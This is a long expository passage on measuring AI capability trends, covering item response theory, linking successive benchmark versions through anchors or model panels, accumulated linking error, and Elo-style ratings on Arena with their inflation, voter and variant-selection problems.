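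Krumdick and colleagues found that a single factor explained almost 70% of the variance in their results, and that at most three factors could be distinguished from noise. A one-ability model predicted accuracy about as well as a three-ability model with 16 adaptively chosen items, but the three-ability model did better on every task with 128 items.

*Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines what a single score for each model leaves out, using the results of 1,348 models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Two of the models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers in total, but OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in order and Smaug was better at logical deduction.

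Some of the differences were unrelated to subject matter. Many models did better on items with a particular correct answer, such as "Yes" or option A. Luo and colleagues estimated this tendency for each model and removed it from the scores. Two models whose totals had differed by 14 answers then moved hundreds of places in opposite directions. The moves were probably this large partly because many models had similar scores, since Krumdick and colleagues note that most models on the leaderboard that supplied these data are adaptations of a few base models. The scoring method also contributed to the tendency. In a separate test on four benchmarks, the tendency was stronger when the evaluators scored the option's letter than when they scored its text.

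Developers also train some models for particular tasks. Six of Land and Bikel's 114 models were reward models, which judge other models' answers. These did better than their own average on questions about which answer people prefer, and worse on mathematics questions. They typically deviated by 0.2 to 0.5 units, on the scale where the standard deviation of all the models is about 1.

Specialisation can change the slope of a trend. Suppose a lab's current model scores 50% on both programming items and other items, and its next model improves by two logits on programming and not at all on the rest. If half the items on the scale are programming items, the model's estimated ability will rise by 0.8 logits. If three-quarters are programming items, it will rise by 1.3. Progress would appear to speed up if benchmark makers added programming tests while labs were concentrating on programming.

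### Whether the results are independent

Multiplying the probabilities of all the cells is correct only if the results are independent once the abilities and difficulties are fixed. Given those values, knowing whether a model solved one item must not help predict whether it will solve another.

Items often fail this condition because they resemble each other. Suppose a 100-item test consists of 20 questions in five near-identical versions each. If a model that solves one version always solves the other four, the test contains only 20 separate pieces of evidence. The true standard error at a 50% score is then 0.45 logits, while the formula gives 0.2. Yen's Q3 is a standard check for pairs of items whose results remain correlated after the fit. *CalibratedRubric* recommends it for AI evaluations but reports no results from it.

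Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that a model's results on different questions can also be dependent because the questions share a writing style. The same people usually write all of a benchmark's questions, with one wording for each, and language models are sensitive to wording. If the writers' style happens to suit a model, the model does better on many questions at once, and adding more questions in the same style will not average out the advantage.

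Models resemble each other too, partly because their developers train them on much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that this agreement is higher among more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models making rough numerical estimates erred in the same direction on the same items, with correlations between models of about 0.4 to 0.8. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of this, which leaves similar training text and features of the questions as possible causes.

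Some of this similarity is harmless, because under IRT most models should fail hard items anyway. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, fitted results from 72 models on one leaderboard and 451 on another, and found that the leftover correlation between models shrank when they allowed items to differ in difficulty. The remaining similarity is a problem for estimating difficulty, because ten near-copies of one model are counted as ten independent sources of evidence. Land and Bikel reduced this problem by choosing models whose patterns of right and wrong answers had pairwise correlations below 0.8.

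### Whether an item is equally hard for every model

IRT also assumes that an item has the same difficulty for every model. An item shows differential item functioning when it is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. Testers detect this by comparing members of the two groups who have the same ability, which requires a fair way to match them. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) explains that matching is hard for benchmarks in several languages because the language itself changes how well a model does overall, so there is no neutral measure of ability to match on.

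The same problem arises with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Doing so should help more with a multi-step calculation than with recalling a date. If so, difficulty estimates based on older models will be too high for multi-step calculations and about right for recall items. Reasoning models will then appear to jump in ability by an amount that depends on how many such calculations the test contains.

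There is little direct evidence on this. Krumdick and colleagues left reasoning models out of their main analysis because of the models' cost and extra settings. They then tested one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 16 tasks and saw no significant loss of accuracy in their predictions. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model. They also predicted accuracy on whole tasks, so some items could have become easier and others harder without affecting the result.

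A bigger obstacle is that few models have answered any given item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) presents an archive of 10.7 million responses, but the number of models per dataset ranges from only 11 to 252. Human tests often have thousands of candidates, yet *test and item information functions in dexter* (dexterities, 2018), a guide to a testing program, shows that one test's information curve is visibly uncertain even with 5,753 candidates. If 12 models each try an item once, the standard error of its difficulty is at least 0.58 logits. Repeated attempts reduce this error, but they only measure the same 12 models more precisely.

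Sun and colleagues used 12 models for most of their benchmarks, with between 4 and 32 attempts at each item. To see whether that was enough, they removed one model at a time and estimated the difficulties again. The new estimates correlated with the originals at 0.99 on average and 0.91 in the worst case. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *RIDE* that adding five models to a set of 35 barely changed the order of difficulty. These checks show that no single model dominates the estimates. They are weaker evidence that the difficulties will hold for next year's models, because the estimates being compared share nearly all their data.

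A shortage of AI models also limits how complex a formula researchers can fit. By a standard criterion that penalises extra parameters, the Rasch model beat the two-parameter model on 21 of Sun and colleagues' 25 benchmarks. On the other four, the two-parameter estimates were unstable. Most of their attempts to fit two or three abilities per AI model also failed to converge. These results justify using the simpler formula on these data, but they are weak evidence that items have equal discrimination or that AI models have a single ability, because a dozen AI models are too few to reveal much more complexity.

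### What the number means

Jo and Wilson argue that reporting the percentage of correct answers also relies on a theory of capability. It treats every question as equally informative, treats errors as random noise, and defines capability as average performance on that set of questions. IRT instead defines capability as a hidden ability that makes success more or less likely on each item. A model can therefore have the same accuracy on two tests but different abilities.

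Jo and Wilson found such a case when they tested seven small open models on eight tasks. One Qwen model was equally accurate at spotting words from a given category and at recognising sarcasm, but IRT gave it a higher ability on the first task because those questions were harder. The models ranked mostly the same under both theories. Other theories describe a model by the separate skills it has mastered, and two of these, applied to the same answers, gave markedly different scores for social reasoning. Jo and Wilson do not think any one theory is best. They ask evaluators to state which one they use and, where feasible, to check whether their conclusions hold under another.

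On the frozen benchmark in the earlier example, progress slows when measured by accuracy but stays steady when measured by ability.

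## Putting successive versions on one scale

That scale stays steady only while the items stay the same. If a researcher fits last year's and this year's versions of a benchmark separately, each fit has its own zero point and unit, so the abilities are not comparable. Linking puts both sets of results on one scale. Educational testers developed it because they issue new exam papers every year and want a given score to keep its meaning. *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking* (Kolen and Brennan, 2014) sets out the standard methods.

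Kolen and Brennan describe equating as the strictest form of linking. It requires two tests built to the same specifications, and it makes their scores interchangeable. A benchmark that its makers have deliberately made harder rarely meets that requirement. Its versions can still be put on one scale, but the conversion is between two somewhat different tests.

### Shared items or shared test-takers

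To tell a harder paper from weaker candidates, testers keep something the same across both papers.

In a common-item design, some questions, called anchors, appear in both versions of a test. Suppose last year's pupils got 50% of the anchors right and this year's got 62%. The anchors have not changed, so this year's pupils are about 0.5 logits more able. If both groups scored 50% on the rest of the test, the new questions must be about 0.5 logits harder than the ones they replaced.

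In a common-test-taker design, the same people take both versions of the test, which need not share any items. *Common person equating with the Rasch model* (1985) put 14 forms of a reading test on one scale even though no item appeared on more than one form. The drawback is that people's abilities change. *Diagnosing Noisy Anchors*, a note on a similar exercise, warns that they are generally less stable than item difficulties.

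An AI model stays the same unless somebody alters its weights, the numbers it learned in training, while published items often get easier as their answers spread. Benchmark maintainers can link versions by keeping some old items in each new one, as LiveBench does, or by rerunning a fixed panel of old models on every version, as Buchanan and colleagues did with 19 agents on Terminal-Bench. The Epoch Capabilities Index also links benchmarks through the models they share. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) applies the same idea within single benchmarks, using 3,467 to 4,680 shared models to link groups of items that were calibrated separately.

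### A worked example

Suppose that a benchmark has 100 items, and that its maintainers replace them all and run five existing models on both versions.

| Model | Score on old version | Score on new version | Drop in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 25% | 0.48 |
| B | 48% | 24% | 1.07 |
| C | 55% | 36% | 0.78 |
| D | 62% | 47% | 0.61 |
| E | 70% | 45% | 1.05 |

The average drop is 0.8 logits, which is the estimated increase in difficulty. A new model then scores 60% on the new version, or 0.4 logits. Adding 0.8 gives 1.2 logits, which is about 77% on the old version. That is higher than model E's old score of 70%, although comparing 60% with 70% directly would make the new model look worse.

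The drops vary a good deal, as they would by chance alone on tests of this size. The standard error of their average is about 0.12 logits, which gives a 95% interval of about 71% to 82% for the converted score. This interval leaves out chance variation in the new model's own result. Real agents vary too. Buchanan and colleagues' fitted line converts 50% on the old Terminal-Bench to about 54% on the new one, but one agent scored more than 7 points above the line.

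The conversion also assumes that the new version is harder by the same amount for every kind of model. Kolen and Brennan call this group invariance and list it among the properties of a sound equating. Maintainers can check this assumption by calculating the drop in score separately for, say, reasoning models and other models.

### Three ways to calibrate

Calibration means estimating each item's difficulty and discrimination. *IRT Equating using mirt*, a tutorial by Briggs with simulated exam data, explains three ways to calibrate two versions that share items.

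Separate calibration fits each version on its own and then converts one scale to the other:

ability on old scale = A × (ability on new scale) + B

B corrects the zero point and A the unit. Item difficulties convert the same way, and discriminations are divided by A. The Rasch model already fixes the unit, so only the shift B is needed, as with the 0.8 logits in the example.

The simplest ways to find A and B compare the averages or spreads of the anchors' estimates in the two fits, but a single badly estimated anchor can distort these. In *Developing a Common Metric in Item Response Theory*, Stocking and Lord (1982) proposed a method that uses the anchors' whole curves, choosing A and B so that the two fits predict nearly the same total score on the anchors at every level of ability. On data from 12 sittings of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, a simpler method worked well for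 the verbal sections and most of the mathematics. Where it failed, Stocking and Lord's method did better, especially for the discriminations.

Briggs simulated two groups of 500 students who took 20-item tests with ten items in common. The second group's average ability was 0.5 higher and its spread was 0.8 times as large. Fitting each group separately set its average to 0 and its spread to 1, which hid both differences. Linking the two fits through the common items should recover them.

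| Method | B (true value 0.5) | A (true value 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Averages of difficulty and discrimination | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Average and spread of difficulty | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Stocking and Lord's curves | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Fixed anchor values | 0.50 | 0.71 |

All four methods estimated the shift, B, closely but underestimated A. A matters as much as B to a forecaster because it converts the rate of progress from one version's scale to the other's. With an A of 0.51 instead of 0.8, a steady trend would seem to slow by more than a third after the update. These results come from one simulated dataset with few anchors, and Briggs warns that such estimates are noisy, but many AI benchmarks would have far fewer than 500 test-takers.

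Concurrent calibration fits both versions together and treats the items that a test-taker never saw as missing data. This puts all items and abilities on one scale without a conversion step. But each update re-estimates every ability, so previously published figures change.

Fixed-parameter calibration, the last method in the table, keeps the anchors' earlier estimates and fits only the new items. This leaves published abilities unchanged, but it also preserves any error in the anchors' estimates.

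In *Growing Pains* (April 2026), Habba, Itzhak and colleagues brought fixed-parameter calibration to language models. They used existing results from 395 models on six datasets and 428 models on the 57 subject tests of MMLU, and added the datasets or subjects one at a time. With 100 anchors per dataset, they predicted models' full scores to within 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The error did not increase as the suite grew, and concurrent calibration was no more accurate. Anchors that covered the range of items worked better than those with the highest discrimination, which clustered together. The method needed about 100 reference models to be reliable on the six datasets, but only 25 on MMLU.

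These results are promising for cutting the cost of testing, but they are weaker evidence about trends. Habba and colleagues added the datasets in random order. Real benchmarks tend to get harder over time, while the models tested on them get stronger. Forecasters need a link that stays accurate when both change together.

### Lessons from school grades

Educational testers face a similar problem when they measure how much children learn between, say, the third and eighth grades. No single test suits both ages, so each grade's test shares some items with the next grade's, and testers use these shared items to put all the scores on one scale. This method, called vertical scaling, is the closest human parallel to tracking AI from school arithmetic to research mathematics.

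Vertical scales have a mixed record, partly because the subject changes from grade to grade. Mathematics is mostly arithmetic in the early grades and includes algebra later, so a point of growth reflects different skills in different grades. Kolen and Brennan distinguish growth in what a particular grade teaches from growth across the whole subject. A pupil who has spent a year on fractions will usually show more growth on that year's material than across the whole subject.

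The choice of statistical method also affects the scale. When American test publishers replaced an older scaling method with IRT in the 1980s, some found that the gaps between pupils narrowed with age, whereas they had widened on the old scales. Whether weak pupils appeared to be falling further behind therefore depended partly on the method. Kolen and Brennan apply both methods to one multi-grade set of tests. A scale covering many years of AI progress has the same weakness, since a different method could stretch the early years relative to the recent ones and change the shape of the trend.

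### How linking errors add up

Each link in a chain adds error. Suppose the random error is 0.15 logits per link, slightly more than in the worked example. Independent errors partly cancel, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of links. After eight updates, it is 0.15 × √8, or about 0.42 logits.

A bias in the same direction at every update accumulates. At 0.1 logits per update, it reaches 0.8 logits after eight updates. If the updates are quarterly and true ability grows by one logit a year, the forecaster will measure 2.8 logits of progress over two years instead of 2, overstating the rate by 40%. The random error would leave the yearly rate uncertain by only about 0.2 logits. In a long series, small biases are therefore a greater danger than random error, even when they are too small to notice at any single update.

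Adding models to the panel reduces the random error but not any bias that all the models share. With the scatter in the worked example, using about 14 models instead of five would keep the total random error under 0.2 logits after eight updates.

Linking each version directly to one reference version avoids chaining links from one version to the next. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) did this in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* for the Duolingo English Test, whose items change continually. They calibrated four quarters separately and linked three of them to the fourth. They repeated each link with 200 plausible sets of item estimates so that the final figures reflected uncertainty about the link. The resulting item difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data.

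However, Duolingo had hundreds of thousands of test-takers per quarter, and its versions were only months apart. Direct links between distant versions of an AI benchmark soon stop working, because old models fail nearly everything on the new version and new models solve nearly everything on the old one. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) addresses this with a set of anchor items, each with a success rate between 20% and 80% for at least one panel model. Few anchors are near the level of a model far outside the panel's range, so the method generates new items for that model and places them on the existing scale.

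### When the anchors change

Leaked anchors are a likely source of steady bias. Suppose the anchors have a difficulty of 0 and the new models have a true ability of 1, so the models should solve 73% of the anchors. Suppose also that the anchors are in the training data, and the models recall a third of the answers they would otherwise get wrong. They then solve 82%, which corresponds to an ability of 1.5.

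The error then spreads to the new items. If the models solve half of these without having seen them before, the items' true difficulty is 1, but the fit puts it at 1.5 to match the inflated abilities. Progress therefore looks half a logit greater than it was. A later model that has never seen the anchors also gets an ability of 1.5 if it solves half of the new items. *Investigating the Impact of Compromised Anchor Items on IRT Equating* (Jurich, DeMars and Goodman, 2012) found this effect in simulated exams, where cheating on the anchors raised the equated scores of everyone who took the compromised exam.

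Linking versions through a panel of old models will still exaggerate the new version's difficulty if the models saw the old version in training, because their scores will drop too far on the new one. The safest models for the panel are those whose training ended before the old version appeared, but these are also the weakest and the first to fail every question.

Anchors can also become harder, for instance when a website that a task depends on disappears, and this makes progress look slower than it is. An item's difficulty can change even if its wording doesn't. In 1986, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a national survey of American schoolchildren, showed an implausibly large fall in reading scores since 1984. Investigators traced much of the fall to changes in the order and timing of items that the two surveys shared. Kolen and Brennan treat the episode as a warning about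 common items. A new prompt or answer format could similarly distort scores on an AI benchmark.

Testers look for anchors whose difficulty has changed relative to the rest. Jewsbury and colleagues made a provisional link, dropped the worst-fitting 10% of anchors, and repeated this up to five times. Such screening works well when a few anchors have leaked, but fails when they all leak together because none stands out. Keeping the anchors private protects better, and comparing them with new items of the same kind can reveal a leak that affects the whole set.

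### Retired models, changed scaffolds and missing results

Rerunning old models requires access to them. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) found that developers typically stop serving a model version after sixteen months. Anyone can keep a copy of a model with downloadable weights, but a closed model becomes unavailable unless its developer makes an exception. Developers also change the weights behind some model names, so the "same" model may differ between two tests.

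Agents must also be run with the same scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. Buchanan and colleagues found a 20-point gap between scaffolds for GPT-5.4. Near the middle of the scale, that is about 0.8 logits, as much as the whole change in difficulty in the worked example. A maintainer who takes old scores from the archive but runs the new version with a better scaffold will underestimate how much harder the new version is.

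Many published results also cannot be linked because they give only a total score, and a common-item design needs each model's score on the shared items alone. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that every benchmark run produces item-level results, but evaluators routinely discard them once they have the total. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses some of its 64 benchmarks as anchors, notes that developer-reported scores are concentrated in the older anchors. Developers choose their own test settings, so the early part of such a scale is the least consistent.

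### Artificial Analysis versions as separate items

Zhang and colleagues needed a single ability scale for 2024 to 2026. They could not use the Artificial Analysis index as published because it had gone through three named versions, and the firm had changed the scale at least five more times without giving the index a new version name. After such a change, a model's score was typically between 56% and 88% of its previous score.

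They analyzed the separate benchmarks behind the index and treated each version of a benchmark as a different item, with its own difficulty and discrimination. They compared successive archived copies of the firm's website and inferred that a new version had begun when more than half of the models in both copies had new scores and the median change was at least one percentage point. This gave 40 items from 33 benchmark measures. Results from models tested on several versions made it possible to place those versions on one scale. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had results on 17 of the items, spread over the whole period.

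On the resulting scale, the ability of the best available model rose by about one standard deviation a year, with the standard deviation taken across all models on sale. The typical standard error for a model was 0.12 on the same scale. As a check, Zhang and colleagues joined the published index across its changes by comparing the models that appeared before and after each change. The two scales ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99.

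This is a sensible way to repair a broken series, because it doesn't rely on a benchmark with the same name having the same difficulty. But the agreement in rank is weak evidence about the spacing between models, which determines the slope of a trend. The rule for detecting versions would also treat two versions as one if the firm changed a test and ran only new models on it, because no old score would change.

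The S-curve may also fit some benchmarks badly. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) lets each benchmark have its own rising curve on a shared scale. This approach still assumes that models rank in the same order on every benchmark, so it includes an optional correction for models that are unusually good or bad at particular tasks.

### What maintainers need to publish

Outsiders should not have to reconstruct versions from archived web pages. Maintainers can make a trend recoverable by publishing the following with each update:

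- A version number and date, with a permanent identifier for every item and a list of those added, removed or edited. The identifiers can be public even if the questions are secret.
- Results for the same panel of models on the old and new versions, run with the same scaffold, prompts and limits on time and computing. The panel should include models near the current frontier as well as some with downloadable weights.
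- Each panel model's result on each item, including repeated attempts. A table of right and wrong answers is enough to calculate a link without revealing the questions.
- The exact model versions and settings, and the model's full responses where secrecy allows, so that others can rescore them if an answer key turns out to be wrong.
- The date on which each anchor became public, if it has, and any sign that it has leaked.
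- The estimated change in difficulty with its standard error, and the method used to calculate it.

If maintainers can provide only one of these, it should be the panel's scores on both versions. They need to run the panel when they release the update, because many of its members may no longer be available a year and a half later.

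## Elo-style ratings of models and problems

Chess federations use Elo ratings to rank all their players on one scale, even though players join, improve and retire, and most never play each other. A player's rating rises with each win and falls with each loss. Testers now rate AI models in the same way, and the opponents can be other models, human programmers or test problems.

### The formula

Only the gap between two ratings matters. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score is

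1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The expected score is the chance of winning, with a draw counted as half a win. Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, or odds of 10 to 1.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry had published the same model in 1952 in a different notation. Each player has a positive strength, π, and A's chance of beating B is

π_A / (π_A + π_B)

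A player with three times the opponent's strength wins three games in four. A player's Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the player's strength, plus a constant, so doubling the strength adds about 120 points.

Testers can also treat each attempt at a problem as a contest, which the model wins if it solves the problem. The Elo formula then becomes the Rasch model in different units, with the problem's rating as its difficulty. Every 400 points of rating difference multiplies the odds of success by 10, so one logit is about 174 points. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, LMArena calls converting its estimates to chess-like ratings "purely cosmetic", because the conversion doesn't change any predictions.

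### Updating after each result, or fitting everything at once

Chess ratings change after every game:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

The constant K sets how far one result can move a rating. Suppose that K is 32 and that a model rated 1500 solves a problem rated 1700. Its predicted chance of success was 24%, so it gains 32 × 0.76, or about 24 points, and rises to 1524. The problem loses the same amount and falls to 1676. A failure would have lowered the model's rating by only about 8 points. If 24% was the right estimate, the occasional large gains and frequent small losses cancel out over many attempts. If the model succeeds more often than that, its rating climbs until the predictions match its results.

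The final ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose models A and B start with equal ratings and compete against each other twenty times. If A wins the first ten contests and B wins the last ten, A finishes about 130 points behind B. This makes some sense for chess players, whose recent games are better evidence of their current strength. But the strength of an AI model with fixed weights doesn't change, so the order of its results carries no information about it.

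The alternative is to fit all the results together, as with IRT. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompt and vote for the better one, originally updated its ratings after each vote. Its founders, the research group LMSYS, found that these ratings varied considerably. They first averaged over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, and then switched to a Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes together, as LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains. They could do this because they had the full history of contests and most of the models did not change. As with concurrent calibration, each new batch of votes shifts the published ratings a little.

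### What holds each scale still

LMSYS's project became a company, LMArena, now called Arena. Its ratings are relative to the other models in its pool, so they stay comparable over time only if unchanged models continue to be compared with new ones, on similar prompts and by similar voters. For this reason, LMSYS treats dated versions of a company's model as separate models where it can.

Other ratings place models on a scale set by human contestants. Codeforces, a website for programming contests, rates both its contestants and its problems, and a contestant has about an even chance of solving a problem with the same rating. The benchmark CodeElo submits models' programs to the Codeforces judging system and converts the results into a rating on the human scale. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use a continuously updated set of problems from Codeforces and two other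 major competitions, and rate each model by its results on problems of known difficulty. They object that CodeElo relies on archived problems, which makes it hard to tell reasoning from memorisation.

This design helps forecasting because contestants' results supply the difficulty ratings, so new problems need no anchors in common with old ones. But the scale shifts if the contestants' abilities change. If contestants each started using AI help worth 100 points, their own ratings would stay about the same, since they compete with one another, but they would have a 64% chance of solving problems they used to solve half the time. Codeforces would then rate those problems about 100 points lower, and a model that solves half of them would lose 100 points without having changed.

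Problems that are hard for people may be easy for models. A person rated 2000 should solve about 5% of problems rated 2500. If a model solves half of the problems rated 2000 and 20% of those rated 2500, the easier set gives it a rating of 2000 and the harder set gives it about 2260. Its overall rating then depends on the mix of problems. Ratings based on contest standings also depend on speed, because Codeforces contests usually award fewer points for later solutions. A model that answers within minutes can outrank people who solve harder problems.

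Testers who estimate the ratings of both models and problems from the models' results alone have no fixed rating to compare the others against. They can keep the scale the same from one set of problems to the next only by using shared anchors or a shared panel of models.

### Inflation and deflation

Ratings can rise or fall across a whole pool even when no model in it has changed. When ratings update after each contest, the winner gains the points that the loser gives up. Suppose that every new model starts at 1500, and that a weak one drops to 1400 and is then removed. The 100 points it lost stay with the remaining models, so their average rises although none of them has improved, which is called rating inflation. The opposite happens when a strong new model starts at 1500, far below its proper level, and takes points from older models as it rises. AI leaderboards often lose weak models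 and add strong ones, so the average rating could drift in either direction.

Fitting everything at once removes this transfer of points, but the zero point is still set by convention. Suppose three models are rated 1400, 1500 and 1600, and the scorer always sets the average to 1500. A fourth model then arrives that is 200 points better than the best of them. To keep the average at 1500, the scorer must lower every rating by 75. The old leader drops from 1600 to 1525, although its odds against its old rivals are the same, and the new model gets 1725 instead of 1800. A forecaster who compared the leading model's published rating before and after would record 125 points of progress instead of 200.

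Pinning one unchanged model to a fixed rating prevents this shift. The pinned model should be near the middle of the pool, because the results of a model that loses nearly every contest provide little information about its opponents. Ratings from different pools are not comparable. In early September 2026, two models tied for the lead on Arena's coding leaderboard with 1552 points, while the leader on its general text leaderboard had 1507, but this does not show that the coding leaders were better models than the text leader.

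### Changing prompts and voters

On Arena, it can be hard to tell whether a rating gap reflects the models themselves or the conditions under which they were compared. In June 2023, OpenAI replaced the March version of GPT-4 with a new one. The March version was rated 1201 and its successor 1152, a gap that predicts 57% of votes for the older model. LMSYS suggested that users might prefer the March version, that their prompts or voting habits might have shifted, or that the March version might have gained from never facing the newer models. LMSYS could test this only because the March version was still available. When they put it back on the site, it still did well in its first 1,000 new votes, which favours the first explanation.

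*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the share of Arena prompts in English fell from over 80% in April 2023 to about half in January 2025. Russian grew from 1% to 15.7% of prompts by December 2024. A model that handles many languages well benefits from this shift only if Arena still shows it to users. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had in effect stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, though its code listed only 47 as retired.

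"The Leaderboard Illusion" simulated the effect of retiring a model when the kind of task changes, using four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind and 20% of the time on the second. When D was retired as the contests moved from the first kind to the second, its early losses to B still counted in full, and it had no chance to offset them with later wins. The fitted ranking of the four models differed from the ranking with D still competing. Since July 2025, Arena has given more weight to contests of models that appear rarely. This corrects for unequal numbers of votes, but it cannot supply the missing results of old models on new kinds of prompt.

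Careless votes shrink the gaps between ratings. If three votes in ten are cast at random, a true win rate of 76% appears as 68%, and a 200-point gap shrinks to about 130. Removing careless voters therefore widens the gaps. Arena began to filter out users with statistically odd voting patterns in September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. In *am-ELO*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) instead estimate each voter's ability along with the models' ratings, so that votes from poor judges count for less.

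In May 2026, Arena also began to count votes from ordinary single-model chats, a tenth of which it turns into contests between two models. The prompts in these contests are longer, harder and more often about coding. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left, and that models had an advantage if they came from the same company as the model the user had been talking to, so it added a term to the fit for each bias. The public LMArena ranking code can adjust for the style of answers in the same way. These corrections are sensible, but each one changes what the rating measures, and a plot of published scores will contain a small step at each change.

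### Cycles

Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings also assume that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A will beat C by more still. Suppose that a third of prompts are about coding, a third about writing and a third about mathematics, and that the better model always wins the vote:

| Prompts | Best | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | A | B | C |
| Writing | B | C | A |
| Mathematics | C | A | B |

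Suppose models A, B and C are compared equally often on coding, mathematics and writing. A beats B on coding and mathematics, B beats C on coding and writing, and C beats A on writing and mathematics, so each model beats the next two-thirds of the time. If all three pairs meet equally often, an Elo fit gives the models equal ratings and wrongly predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. If A and C never meet, the fit puts A 120 points above B and B 120 points above C. It then predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%.

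Singh and colleagues demonstrated such inconsistencies only in simulation, so their work does not show how common cycles are among real models. The risk is greatest in comparisons across several years. A leading model of 2026 is not compared directly with one retired in 2023, so the gap between their ratings depends entirely on chains of matchups with models in between.

### Choosing which model to submit

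*The Leaderboard Illusion* caused a dispute mainly because of its findings on private testing. Arena let developers test unreleased models anonymously and publish only the score of the one they chose to release. In March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 of these unreleased models on the site. Most of the team behind the study worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

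Measured ratings depend partly on luck, so the highest of many tends to be too high. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains from picking the best variant of about 100 points for ten variants in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Arena replied that they had drawn the variants' scores from a bell curve with an arbitrary spread, and that this spread determined the result. Arena's own simulation, which started from real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. That gain would fade as users cast new votes after the release.

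Arena's figure is the more plausible estimate of the effect of luck alone. In September 2026, a model with about 27,000 votes had a margin of error of ±5 points. With 3,000 votes, the margin would be about ±15 points, and the highest-rated of 27 identical models would be rated about 15 points too high on average. If the leading rating rises by 100 points a year, 15 points is about eight weeks of progress.

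Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069. As Arena pointed out, the margins of error overlap, so the difference is not evidence of a fault in the ratings. But a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the measurement error.

Variants can also have real differences in quality. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note on the simulation, treats choosing between such variants as legitimate because a benchmark should help developers find their best model. That is reasonable if the higher-rated variant is better in general, but it may only be better at pleasing Arena's voters. An LMArena statement quoted by Willison (2025) described the Llama 4 entry that Meta submitted as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then added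 the version that Meta had released for download.

Developers can also train on the prompts they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. They trained three copies of a small model that differed only in their share of Arena training data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, the copy trained on no Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons with a fixed opponent, and the copy trained on 70% Arena data won 49.9%, a gain of about 200 Elo points. Scores on MMLU did not improve.

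Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so the gain on the live site could be much smaller. But even a quarter of that gain would exceed the effect of luck, and fresh votes would not remove it. The gain matters more to a forecaster than private testing does, because the trend will be too steep if developers tune their models to voters' tastes more each year.

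Arena's policy in force from April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets any developer test several variants privately before release. Arena marks the score of a model tested this way as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release. This helps correct for variants that scored well by luck, but not for those tuned to do well on Arena. Arena also now keeps a public list of retired models. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's annualised revenue from paid evaluations had reached $100 million by June 2026.

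### A hundred points a year

In December 2023, GPT-4 Turbo led Arena with 1217 points. In the week to 6 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 1507, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly round-up of the rankings. The top score rose 290 points in 33 months, or about 105 a year. This figure is rough because Arena changed its methods several times in between, and two data points are not enough to tell whether the rise was steady.

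The top ten models that September were all within 15 points of each other, so the leader could expect at most 52% of votes against the tenth. Arena now prints a range of possible ranks beside each model to reflect such near-ties. Over several years, however, small differences build up. If the leading rating rises by 100 points a year, the newest leader's record against an old one should look like this:

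| Age of the old leader | Rating gap | Odds of beating it | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 2 years | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 3 years | 300 | 5.6 to 1 | 85% |
| 5 years | 500 | 18 to 1 | 95% |

A steady gain in Elo rating means only that a model's odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by the same factor each year. Each vote records which answer a user preferred, but not how strongly. A model that gives the same answers as its rival in a slightly clearer layout could win nine votes in ten, which would put it about 380 points ahead.

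A large advance can also raise a model's rating only slightly. In November 2025, Arena classed 5.5% of its prompts as expert-level and gave them a separate leaderboard, on which it found sharper differences between models. If a new model beat its predecessor on all of those prompts and tied with it on the rest, it would take 52.75% of the votes overall. That would raise its overall rating by only 19 points, less than the average quarterly rise, while its lead on the expert leaderboard would have no upper limit.

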